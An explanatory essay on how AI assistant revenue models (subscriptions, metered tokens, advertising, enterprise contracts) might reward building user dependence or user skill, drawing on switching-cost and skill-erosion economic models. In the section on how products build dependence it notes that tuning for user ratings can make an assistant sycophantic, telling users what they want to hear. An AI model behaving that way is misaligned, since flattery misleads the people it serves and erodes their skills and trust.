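# Commercial incentives for AI products to build user dependence or user skill

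## How AI assistants earn money and what it means to depend on one

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Suppose an office worker asks one for a spreadsheet formula that adds up March sales in the northern region. The assistant can write the formula, which the worker pastes in and forgets, or it can explain how conditional sums work, give a hint, and let the worker write it. The explanation takes perhaps ten minutes instead of ten seconds, but the worker may not need to ask again next month.

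The company selling the assistant seems to have a stake in which of these happens. A worker who never learns the formula comes back every month, while one who learns it may come back with something harder or not at all. The ways AI companies earn money may push them toward assistants that leave users less able to work unaided or less likely to use an alternative. Whether they do depends largely on what the company gains or loses when the worker asks again.

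### What one more hour of use is worth to the seller

The seller pays for the computing power behind every answer, so whether an extra hour of use is profitable depends on how the seller charges. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, usage-based access for developers, enterprise offerings and advertising. Most of the industry's income falls into these categories.

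Under a flat subscription, the customer pays a fixed monthly price, so another hour of use brings in no revenue but uses computing power the seller has to pay for. This is why the plans have caps. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article on research by the economist Alex Smolin and two co-authors, gives the example of Anthropic's plans, which ran from $20 to $200 a month and differed mainly in how much computing the subscriber could use. Within a single month, the seller makes the most from subscribers who hardly use the product. Heavy use brings in money only indirectly, when a subscriber hits the cap and upgrades, or has come to rely on the product too much to cancel. The seller therefore needs subscribers to renew, and benefits from long sessions only so far as they lead to renewals.

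Metered pricing charges for use, usually per token, a fragment of text that the model processes. Developers who build the model into their own software mostly pay this way. An extra hour of use earns the seller the price of the tokens minus the cost of computing them. That margin can be small. Smolin takes the per-token prices that developers pay, with no volume discounts, as a sign that sellers were putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. Anthropic's later accounts look healthier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion in computing costs. That is about two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. These figures are averages over all the company's products and don't show the profit on each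 additional token, but they suggest that extra metered use is now profitable.

Customers want finished tasks, though, and billing by the token means a provider earns more from a rambling answer than a short one, at least until the customer notices the bill. Anthropic says it has moved the other way. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors its newer model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous one. A seller does that if it expects customers to buy more tasks when each one costs less.

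With business contracts, the employer pays and the employee uses the product. A fixed fee per employee works like a subscription, so extra use costs the seller money. Other contracts set a minimum monthly spend in return for lower token prices, one of the designs that Smolin's theory favors. Under these contracts, extra use costs the seller money until the customer reaches the minimum, and earns the seller money after that. Pricing seems to be moving toward charging for usage. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes expected usage charges to displace subscriptions and described the company's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", meaning that customers keep buying without promising to.

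Spending varies enormously. Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, but Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code averaged under $75 a month. The worker with the sales formula brings in little revenue, and the large sums presumably come from programmers and from software that calls the model automatically.

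Advertising lets a company earn money from free users, who otherwise only cost it money. More use creates more places to show ads, so it can bring in more revenue, but how much depends on the conversation. According to OpenAI, in most ChatGPT campaigns advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase, so ten minutes spent comparing laptops may earn more than an evening of algebra homework. OpenAI also launched its ads with a rule that kept them away from health, mental health and politics. Under that rule, a long conversation about depression uses computing power but earns no ad revenue. Any influence advertising has on the product is therefore strongest when users are close to a buying decision.

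*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a monopolist that combines ads with subscriptions and chooses the answer quality, ad intensity and price of each plan. Better answers make ads more valuable, because a system that understands what the user wants can match ads to it. But ads make the answers less valuable, because users trust the answers less or withhold details the assistant needs. When the first effect is strong enough, ad revenue funds useful service for people who would get none from a business that relied on subscriptions alone. The model assumes that better answers make ads more valuable, based on what platforms report about their own ads. It also treats how much each person values good answers as fixed, so users in the model neither gain nor lose skills.

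### Who uses the assistants and who pays

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic had $16.96 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

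OpenAI's revenue has shifted quickly toward businesses. At the start of the year, about 60% came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to figures its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave shareholders in August (IT之家, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*, 2026). By November, Friar was describing the two shares as equal, and business revenue had doubled in a single quarter (东方财富网, *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*, 2026). Anthropic relies much more on businesses, which supplied roughly 80% of its revenue according to Morningstar, and Rijo found no mention of advertising in Anthropic's prospectus.

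OpenAI counted more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week in August 2026. When the figure was nearly 900 million, The Information reported that the vast majority paid nothing. So the typical user of the best-known assistant is on a free plan, while at least half the revenue comes from firms. Free accounts and corporate contracts can create different incentives, so an argument about how the business model affects users has to specify which users.

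### Advertising in ChatGPT

Fidji Simo set out OpenAI's plan for ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Labeled ads would appear below answers for adults in the United States who use the free version or Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads. Simo promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that OpenAI would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

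OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matched ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This trade reflects the fact that messages cost money to provide, which ads help cover.

ChatGPT ads had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by mid-August, and more than 40 countries by the end of that month. On August 31 OpenAI reported an annualized run rate of $1 billion, which means recent sales multiplied out to a full year. In early December, after the Cyber Monday sales, Friar put the run rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Because the $3 billion figure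 was taken at the peak of the shopping season, it is a poor guide to sales after the holidays.

A billion dollars was about 2% of the company's total run rate, which was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, assuming its products would reach 2.75 billion people a week by 2030. The published run rates make the 2026 target look out of reach. Present ad revenue is also too small to explain much about how ChatGPT works, but a company can design a product around money it expects, so the plan to earn $100 billion a year might eventually have a large influence on ChatGPT's design.

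### Dependence, skill and the price of leaving

From here on, "dependence" means that a person would do much worse, or feel unable to cope, without the assistant. This is not necessarily harmful, since most people depend on electricity in the same way and are better off for it.

Deskilling is narrower and means that a person loses a skill they once had because a tool now does the work. An accountant who wrote formulas for ten years and can no longer write one has been deskilled. A trainee who had an assistant from the first day and never learned has instead failed to acquire the skill. This may be the larger problem, since people rarely notice the lack of a skill they never had. The direct test for either is unaided performance, meaning how well the person does the task without the tool, but a single test isn't enough. If our office worker can't write the formula alone today, that shows deskilling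 only if they could write it before, and failure to acquire the skill only if similar people without the assistant did learn. An assistant can try to prevent both through scaffolding, which means giving hints or questions that leave the work to the learner, and giving fewer as the learner's skill grows.

Whether any of this makes money for the seller depends on the user's outside option, meaning what the user can get without the product, including by doing the work alone. The outside option limits how much the seller can charge. In an invented example, a finished monthly report is worth $100 to a freelancer. Doing it alone leaves the freelancer $70 ahead after counting the time it takes, so the assistant is worth at most $30 a month. If the freelancer's skill fades until working alone leaves them only $20 ahead, that maximum rises to $80.

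If an equally good rival assistant is available for $20 a month, the most the first seller can charge falls sharply, because the freelancer can switch. Switching costs are the money, time, data or effort lost in moving from one seller to another. If they come to $15 a month, the first seller can charge at most $35, no matter how much skill the freelancer has lost. In this example, the loss of skill was worth $50 a month to a monopolist but only $5 to a firm with a competitor.

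When the Chinese company DeepSeek began offering strong models at a fraction of the usual price, it gave other sellers' customers a better alternative. Smolin's theory implies that established sellers should respond by cutting prices for mid-range users, who are the most tempted to leave. A seller can also weaken the alternatives within its own range. In the model by Ji and colleagues, the middle plans get worse once the platform introduces ads, which lets it charge more for an ad-free plan that has not improved.

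### Being stuck with one company and being stuck without AI

The freelancer's two problems, vendor lock-in and dependence on AI in general, are easy to confuse. Vendor lock-in means staying with one seller because switching costs exceed the gain from a rival's better offer. Dependence on AI in general means needing an assistant, but not one from any particular company.

Lock-in to one company and loss of skill can each occur without the other. A student who copies from whichever of three open chatbots answers first is multi-homing (using several competing products at once). No company has locked that student in, but the student may be unable to write a paragraph alone. A senior engineer might keep every skill and still be locked in, because the firm has two years of automated workflows built around one company's model.

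A researcher could detect lock-in by watching what customers do when a competitor offers something better or cheaper, and by measuring the cost of switching. Detecting dependence on AI in general requires taking the tool away and testing people. The remedies also differ. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises corporate buyers to resist long contracts in order to limit lock-in. That is sensible, but it would not help an employee who has forgotten how to build a spreadsheet. Easier switching could also deepen general dependence by making AI cheaper and more convenient for everyone. Teaching people to work unaided would not make it any easier for the engineer's firm to switch.

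### How a product might come to build dependence

An assistant could leave its users less capable without anyone intending it. It could also do so by design, if managers decided that users who can't cope alone are worth more. Internal documents or staff testimony would be evidence of this intent.

A company can also build dependence without deciding to. A team might tune the product to raise engagement, meaning how often and how long people use it, or to raise the ratings that users give to answers. If the version that gives users the finished formula scores better than the version that explains it, the team ships the higher-scoring version, and dependence grows as a side effect that nobody measured. Tuning for ratings can also produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Evidence for this explanation would come from which metrics the company optimizes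 and what happens to users' skills when those metrics rise.

The worker may instead have typed "just give me the formula", and the assistant did. Any dependence would then come from the customer's own request, and a company that insisted on a lesson would be overriding that request.

In practice the three overlap. Ratings partly reflect what users asked for, and a company that learns of a harmful side effect and leaves it alone is closer to intending it. The distinction still matters because they need different remedies. A ban on deliberate manipulation would not fix a badly chosen metric, and a better metric would not change what a hurried worker asks for.

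There are roughly three views of these incentives. Some people think dependence is profitable, because users who can't easily work alone or leave will keep paying and will tolerate higher prices or more ads. Others think competition and paid use reward companies for helping users, because customers who can compare products will drop an assistant that doesn't make them better off. A third group thinks users hand over work by choice and often benefit, as people did with calculators, so losing a skill may be worthwhile if it frees time for better uses.

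## The case that dependence pays

In the 1980s, the Oxford economist Paul Klemperer worked out how companies set prices for customers who can't easily leave. The argument that dependence pays applies the same reasoning to AI users who have lost, or never learned, the skill to do a job themselves.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

Klemperer's basic model has two companies selling over two periods. Their products are interchangeable at first, but once a customer has picked one, switching to the other has a cost. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) counts the effort of learning a new product, the nuisance of switching, and "artificial" costs that companies create, such as the loss of a discount for repeat purchases.

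In the second period, a company that wants its rival's customers has to undercut the rival by more than the cost of switching. If it charges everyone the same price, its existing customers get that discount too, so it usually earns more by leaving the rival's customers alone. Both companies then charge high prices, which Klemperer showed can be as high as a cartel's.

Because customers will be so profitable later, companies compete for them early. Suppose a year's service costs $100 to provide, switching to a rival costs the customer $50, and sellers can offer newcomers a special price. In the second year, a seller can charge an existing customer $150, because a rival would charge at least $100 and switching would add $50. Companies that expect this will cut the first-year price to as little as $50. At that price, the first-year discount offsets the second-year overcharge, and the customer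 pays $200 over the two years, exactly what the service cost to provide.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the research, call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. They accept that in the simplest models it leaves customers no worse off overall, as in the example, but they think the outcome is usually worse. Companies may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of lower prices. Prices that start too low and end too high lead people to buy the wrong amounts and switch at the wrong times. A new company can win first-time buyers, but it struggles to take many customers from an established one. When sellers have to charge old and new customers the same price, the average price could rise or fall depending on what customers expect, and Farrell and Klemperer think it more often rises.

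Customers who expect prices to rise later don't necessarily avoid paying more. In Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987), customers know that a company with a large market share will charge more later, so a low first price attracts fewer of them than it otherwise would. Companies then have less reason to cut prices early, and prices in both of the model's two periods can be higher than they would be without switching costs. Beggs and Klemperer also found higher prices and profits in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (1992), which models a market that continues indefinitely, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving each period. That is closer to the market for AI assistants, which has gained new users every year.

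These models mostly assume a simple price per unit, but AI companies often combine a fixed fee with charges for use. Gabrielsen and Vagstad (2002), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs and Non-Linear Pricing*, found that when sellers charge both a fixed fee and a price per unit, they set the unit price at the efficient level, and switching costs only affect how sellers and customers divide the gains. A customer who can't easily leave may still pay too much, but the unit price no longer distorts how much they use.

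OpenAI's free accounts and heavy losses look like the cheap first period, before a company raises prices on users who can't leave. But the losses alone don't show that OpenAI plans to do this, because a company could also lose money if it expected computing to get cheaper or was spending heavily on building better models.

### What a lost skill is worth to a sole seller

A lost skill keeps a customer from going back to working alone, whereas an ordinary switching cost keeps them from moving to a rival. The freelancer's fading skill was worth so much to a monopolist because a monopolist has no rivals, so working alone was the freelancer's only alternative.

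Suppose a user's work is worth 100 a year with the assistant and 80 without it, and serving the user costs 10. A sole seller can charge at most the difference, 20, and so makes 10. Now suppose the assistant does all the work, the user stops practicing, and by the second year their unaided work is worth only 40. The seller can then charge 60 and make 50, although the assistant is no better than before. If the assistant had instead taught the user and raised the value of their unaided work to 90, the seller could charge only 10, which would just cover its costs.

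This argument is powerful because it doesn't assume that the seller deliberately harms anyone. Building teaching into a product takes effort and reduces what the seller can charge, so a seller guided only by profit will neglect it. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, similarly see "no apparent economic incentive" for AI companies to address deskilling.

This argument holds only if the user doesn't foresee the loss. A user choosing between the two assistants in the first year could work out that the one that erodes their skill will leave them with 40 in the second year, while the other will leave them with 90. They would therefore want 50 off the price of the assistant that erodes their skill. That discount cancels the seller's extra profit in the second year, which is also 50. The table gives the seller's total profit over both years, with the prices in brackets.

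| Unaided work in the second year | Profit if users don't look ahead | Profit if users look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 40 | 60 (20, then 60) | 20 (−20, then 60) |
| Stays at 80 | 20 (20, then 20) | 20 (20, then 20) |
| Rises to 90 | 10 (20, then 10) | 20 (30, then 10) |

The prices in the last column come from comparing each assistant with never using one, which would give the user 80 a year, or 160 in total. Someone who expects to be left with 40 in the second year would have to be paid 20 to start, while someone who expects 90 would pay up to 30. The seller makes 20 whatever happens to the user's skill, so it has no reason to prefer any of the three designs. In practice it would probably avoid the first, because many people would take the sign-up payment and never use the product.

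Users probably don't look this far ahead. They notice the time they save today, but skill fades slowly, and they may not notice the loss until the assistant is unavailable. People on free plans have no price to negotiate. An employer who buys the assistant has limited reason to demand a discount for lost skill, because the skill belongs to employees, who could take it to another job. But corporate buyers worry about being stuck with a supplier, and some may start to think about their staff's skills in the same way.

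The example also assumes that the assistant is equally useful to skilled and unskilled people. If skilled people get more out of it, a loss of skill makes the product less valuable. Suppose each point of lost skill takes half a point off the assisted work. When unaided work falls from 80 to 40, assisted work then falls from 100 to 80, and the seller can charge 40 instead of 60. If each lost point takes a full point off the assisted work, the seller gains nothing from deskilling, and if it takes more than a point, the seller earns less than before. Skill may well matter in this way in programming, since someone has to notice when an AI agent has built the wrong thing, and programmers seem to be among AI companies' best customers.

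Finally, there is only one seller. A rival with a similar assistant would make the lost skill worth far less, as it did in the freelancer's case.

### Why people might not go back

So far the user has compared the options and picked the better one. But people also copy each other, which could keep a whole group dependent on AI even when all its members would do better without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

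Each person in the model either works alone or uses AI. Working alone yields a payoff of *s*, the person's skill, which runs from 0 to 1. Using AI yields *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the benefit of AI, *x* is the share of people using it, and *c* is a penalty for everyone producing similar work. Lambiotte sets the penalty to zero for most of the analysis, so using AI yields *b* for experts and beginners alike.

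In Lambiotte's model, a person's skill *s* grows at the rate *r*(1 − *s*) while they work alone, slowing as they near full expertise. While they use AI, it shrinks at the rate *es*, so they lose a constant fraction of what remains in each period. The default for both *r* and *e* is 0.2 per unit of time. If that unit is a week, as Lambiotte suggests for illustration, an expert who starts relying on AI keeps about 37% of their skill after five weeks.

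About once a week, each person in the model looks at someone else at random, and is more likely to copy them if they earn more. People don't consider what they themselves would earn after the change, and an AI user who copies a successful expert earns what a beginner earns.

In a group of experts only, everyone earns 1. Someone who tries AI earns *b*, so AI spreads only if *b* is greater than 1. In a group where everyone has relied on AI for years, anyone who gives it up earns almost nothing at first. Their skill recovers with practice, but they may go back to AI before it does. The group returns to unaided work only if each person who quits, before going back to AI, persuades on average more than one other to quit. Lambiotte shows this happens when the skill of those who quit, averaged over the time they stay off AI, is greater than *b*. With the default settings, *b* must be below 0.32.

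For any *b* between 0.32 and 1, the group stays as it started. If skills didn't fade, people would take up AI when *b* rose above 1 and drop it when *b* fell below 1. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes it easier to stop relying on AI. The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold. By the time everyone relies on AI, they have lost all their skill, so only the speed of relearning matters. But when people forget faster, it takes fewer AI users to tip a mixed group into full reliance.

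Lambiotte then simulated a temporary period of low prices. People picked an option at random in 2% of their decisions, which narrowed the range of benefits at which either outcome could last to between 0.48 and 0.82. The group began with few people using AI and a benefit of 0.6, which Lambiotte temporarily raised to 1.2 before returning it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 weeks, the group returned to unaided work in all 20 runs. At 16 weeks it stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and from 17 weeks on it always did. About four months of cheap AI left most people doing work worth 0.6, while experts working alone had earned close to 1.

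Lambiotte's model has no seller, but if *b* is the benefit left after paying for AI, a company could offer a generous discount for four months and then raise its price until *b* was just above 0.48, without losing most of its users. This is Klemperer's pattern, except that the switching cost arises when customers go back to working alone, and Lambiotte notes that this cost grows the longer they have used AI.

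The model's numbers mean little, since Lambiotte didn't fit it to data. Real people sometimes think ahead, and few would lose a skill completely. The trap also weakens when the assistant works better for skilled people. With a mild penalty for similar work, the range of *b* in which both outcomes can last is 0.24 wide if skill makes no difference to AI-assisted work, but only 0.05 wide if each point of skill adds 0.4 to the value of that work. Where AI already does better than experts, *b* is above 1 and people gain by relying on it, at least until the price goes up.

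*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model in which people keep some of their skill however long they use AI. In its simplest version, where an expert's work is worth 1, both outcomes can last only if *b* lies between 1 and the sum of the skill that people keep and the penalty for similar work. If people keep half their skill and the penalty is 0.25, *b* must lie between 0.75 and 1. Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output can make heavy use harder to reverse, because it removes one of the reasons to stop.

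*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reached a similar result for one person learning alone. The learner hands over more tasks whenever the AI performs better than they do, and so gets less practice. Depending on their initial skill and reliance, they end up either fully skilled or fully reliant, and a more capable AI makes full reliance more likely. The learner's results can improve for a while before falling below what they would have been without AI. Huang and Vishnoi point out that none of this requires bad incentives. A seller could profit from dependence it did nothing to create, so finding that its users are dependent would not show that it wanted them to be.

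### When sellers compete for time

A seller funded by advertising wants the user's time more than a high price. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) studies platforms that earn more the longer people use them and that choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but people who have joined want to spend more time on it. Ichihashi and Kim give habit as one explanation, since someone who has used a service heavily may need more of it later to get the same benefit. Losing a skill could have a similar effect, because the user would need more help to produce the same work.

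Competition can make platforms more or less addictive. People with several platforms to choose from can more easily refuse a bad one, which pushes platforms to be less addictive. But platforms also compete for people's time, which pushes them to be more addictive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much time people have.

If a user has only an hour a day and would spend all of it on a service that isn't addictive, a monopolist has nothing to gain by making its service addictive. Two platforms sharing that hour can each gain by being slightly more addictive than the other. Both therefore become more addictive, and the user is worse off than with a single platform. If the user has plenty of time, a monopolist makes its service as addictive as the user will tolerate, and competition can only help the user. This assumes people use several services at once. If they could join only one, competing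 platforms would drop the addictive features to attract them.

In the same model, platforms that charge a flat price have no reason to be addictive, because extra time earns them nothing. But when people have a fixed amount of time to divide between two or more platforms, they may still be better off with free, addictive ones, because paying can hurt them more than the addictive features would. Limits on use can also help users by leaving platforms less time to compete for. Nobody in the model sets such a limit for themselves, though, because one person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its service.

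People in this model know how addictive each service is before they join, but they can't control how much they use it afterward. So unlike the sole seller in the earlier example, an advertising business could profit even from users who foresee the loss of skill.

The model fits free ChatGPT better than paid plans. A flat subscription is close to the case in which platforms have no reason to be addictive. The model doesn't cover metered pricing, where both revenue and the customer's bill rise with use. Even with free users, more time doesn't always bring in more money when advertisers pay for clicks or purchases.

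### Teaching slowly to keep the learner

An assistant could also hold on to people who are still learning. In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) consider an expert training a novice who has no money and can pay only with work. The novice can leave at any time, taking whatever they have learned. In this model, faster teaching makes the novice more productive but leaves less to teach, which gives the novice less reason to stay.

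The expert profits most by giving the novice just enough free training at the start to produce about 37% of what a fully trained person would, then making the novice work for the rest of the training. The exact fraction is 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year forever, people discount future income at a rate *r*, and training ends after *T* years. After *t* years, a novice can leave and produce *x* a year, or stay and produce 1 a year for themselves from time *T*. They will stay as long as *x* is no more than *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)). The expert keeps everything the novice produces during training. If the novice always produces at that limit, this output is worth *Te*^(−*rT*) at the start, which is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*. The novice then begins by producing 1/*e* a year. With a discount rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years, even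 if the expert could have taught everything in one year.

A company that sells an AI tutor by monthly subscription has a similar reason to stretch out a course. But most of the model's assumptions don't fit AI assistants well. Users have money, so they can pay for lessons directly. They can also learn from a book, a colleague or another chatbot. Many use an assistant to get work done and would keep using it even if it had nothing left to teach them. And the apprentice in the model eventually learns everything, so at most the model explains why a seller might delay teaching, not why it would keep people dependent permanently.

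### When firms can't go back to human workers

A firm that doesn't use AI usually employs people instead. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys all its AI from one foreign seller. The seller charges each firm a fixed fee for access and another fee for use. It can raise these fees only until firms would rather produce with human workers, a limit the paper calls the adoption frontier.

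This limit on what an AI seller can charge falls as AI spreads. Firms that adopt AI need fewer workers, so displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere and their wages fall. A firm that wanted to give up AI could then hire them for less. Suppose the labor to make one unit of a product once cost $50 and now costs $35 because wages have fallen. If AI can do all the work and there is no access fee, the seller can now charge at most $35 per unit instead of $50.

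But that depends on the workers still being able to do the job. If they have lost skill and take twice as long, the labor for one unit costs $70 at the same wage, and the seller can charge more than it could before AI arrived. Workers' skills don't change in the mathematical model, but Athey and Scott Morton raise "capability loss" separately as a question for further research. They warn that a country that lets its own production disappear may find it costly to rebuild, which would weaken its position when bargaining over the price of AI.

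Workers in the model can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm" even if they lose no skill. Cheap AI pushes down their wages. If the seller then raises its fees, products made with AI become more expensive, but firms don't rehire the workers as long as AI remains the better choice. Athey and Scott Morton find that capping one fee doesn't solve the problem because the seller raises the other.

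Treating AI as an import makes sense for most countries, but less so for the United States, where at least some of the profits stay in the economy. The assumption of a single seller is more doubtful. American firms can already choose among several companies' models, including cheap Chinese ones, and a firm whose former workers had lost all their skills could still threaten to switch sellers.

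## The case that competition and paid use reward real help

The opposing view is that if people pay to get something done and can switch sellers when an assistant wastes their time, the seller that helps most should earn most. AI companies are among the main supporters of this view, which is a reason for caution, but some economic models back parts of it.

### What a lost skill is worth when there is a rival

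If a user's work is worth 100 a year with the assistant and 80 without it, a sole seller could charge 20. If the user's unaided work fell to 40, the seller could charge 60. But if a rival sells an equally good assistant for 10, which is what it costs to serve the user, and switching takes time and effort that the user values at 5, the first seller can charge at most 15 in either case. At any higher price, the user would switch.

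| Unaided work in the second year | Sole seller's price | Sole seller's profit | Price with a rival | Profit with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 40 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Stays at 80 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Rises to 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With a rival in the market, the seller no longer gains from letting the user's skill fade, which added 40 to its profit when it was the only seller. Teaching the user until their unaided work is worth 90 still costs the seller 5, because the user would then do better working alone than paying 15. Competition therefore removes the incentive to deskill users but doesn't create one to teach them. A user who looked ahead would pay up to 5 more in the first year to be taught, but that would at most offset the seller's loss.

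The result depends on how easily the user can leave. If switching cost 30 instead of 5, the rival would hold the price down only to 40, and the seller would again gain 20 by letting the user's skill fall to 40.

Competition also protects the user's money better than their skill. With the cheap rival available, someone whose unaided work is worth 40 pays the same 15 as someone whose unaided work is worth 80, so neither has reason to complain. Their difference in skill matters only if every assistant becomes unavailable or all the sellers raise their prices together.

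### Fixed fees and quick answers

When a subscriber pays a flat $20 a month, each question they don't need to ask saves the company some computing. This gives the company a reason to solve the subscriber's problem the first time.

But solving a problem quickly is different from teaching someone to solve it. Suppose the office worker's spreadsheet formula costs 1 cent of computing to write, while a lesson on conditional sums costs 4 cents. The lesson breaks even only if it prevents at least three later requests. A company focused on this month's costs would just provide the formula.

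Both amounts are tiny compared with the subscription fee. If the worker learns enough to cancel, the company loses $20 a month and saves only a few cents. A fixed fee therefore discourages padding and needless conversation, but the company still needs the subscriber to feel the product is worth renewing.

Metered pricing reverses the argument about computing costs. A seller that charges by the token earns money from the three repeat requests that a subscription seller would like to avoid. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers paying for what they used. Rolfes, the analyst Morningstar interviewed, pointed out that customers were using more tokens per task and that their extra spending added to Anthropic's revenue.

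A metered seller can still gain by making each task cheaper, as Rijo reported Anthropic had done, but only if customers notice the difference.

### Whether business buyers check what they get

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it has to pay for much of that even if customers use less or leave. Because of these bills, it can't easily afford to lose customers who feel overcharged, but it also has a strong reason to want more use from those who stay.

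By mid-2026, buyers were watching their AI bills more closely. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a manager at a software company of about 2,000 people. The company compares its AI spending with results every month and makes changes when spending rises but results don't. It had cut its costs by 30% by changing the default model.

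Some customers have used this information to bargain. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes large companies renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about discounts for customers who had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to be more flexible. Anthropic evidently thought many of those customers would pay anyway.

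OpenAI has also begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. OpenAI then pays for wasted tokens and failed attempts, so it gains by finishing each task efficiently. But it gains nothing by teaching the customer's staff to do the task themselves, since it would then have fewer completed tasks to bill for.

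Buyers don't always measure results, though. Meta and Amazon both had internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how much AI they used. LeadDev reports that Meta shut its leaderboard down over concerns that it rewarded consumption, and that Amazon retired its own after employees began using AI to improve their scores. Scott Wu, who runs the coding company Cognition, argues that employers should measure output instead (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). Under such a leaderboard, a wordy assistant may benefit both the employee and the seller.

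Longer contracts could weaken the pressure on sellers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been steering business customers toward multiyear minimum-spend deals that can't be canceled. Some buyers are wary. Michael Levine, finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody could make a three- or five-year bet on AI when another company might leap ahead.

Even careful buyers mostly measure finished work and its cost. They can't tell from either how well their employees would do without the assistant. A company could compare its AI bill with its results every month for years and not notice that its programmers had forgotten how to work unaided.

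### Why a monopolist might sell its best model

A seller with no rivals might still do best by giving users the model they would choose for themselves. Zhong (2025), in *Token Is All You Price*, shows this for a monopolist whose users each want the answer to one question. They all prefer to have it sooner, but some are more impatient than others, and the seller can't tell which ones.

Economists have long known that a monopolist with different kinds of customers may sell several versions of a product and deliberately make the cheap ones worse. An AI company could do this by training a slower or less helpful model for its cheap plan. Zhong finds that the company would earn more by selling everyone the same model with different token caps, which limit how long the model can work on a question.

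In Zhong's model, an answer that arrives after time *t* is worth *e*^(−*rt*) to a user, where *r* is the user's impatience. Patient users lose less by waiting, so they value a long run more. If the cheap plan included long runs, though, patient users would buy that plan instead of a more expensive one. On the plan meant for users with impatience *r*, a late answer is therefore worth less to the seller than to the user:

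*e*^(−*rt*) × (1 − *tG*(*r*)/*g*(*r*))

Here *G*(*r*) is the share of users whose impatience is below *r*, and *g*(*r*) measures how common users with impatience *r* are. The value reaches zero at time *g*(*r*)/*G*(*r*). The seller ends the run there, because extending it on this plan would cost more in lost sales of expensive plans than it would bring in.

Before the cutoff, the seller and the user want the same kind of model. For both, an answer loses value with delay, but each further delay takes away less, so they gain more from an answer that comes early than they lose from one that comes equally late. Zhong proves that one model is best for anyone with such preferences. At each moment, it tests the answer it could confirm most easily, which gives it the best chance of an immediate breakthrough.

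Zhong's example has two equally likely answers, and *r* is spread evenly between 1 and 2. One possible model always takes two units of time. The best model also takes two units on average, but it can finish at any moment. The most impatient users buy one unit of time, which gives them a 39% chance of an answer. Users in the middle buy two units and have a 63% chance, and the most patient have no limit. The seller earns about 0.2 per user this way, roughly eight times what it could earn from the fixed-delay model.

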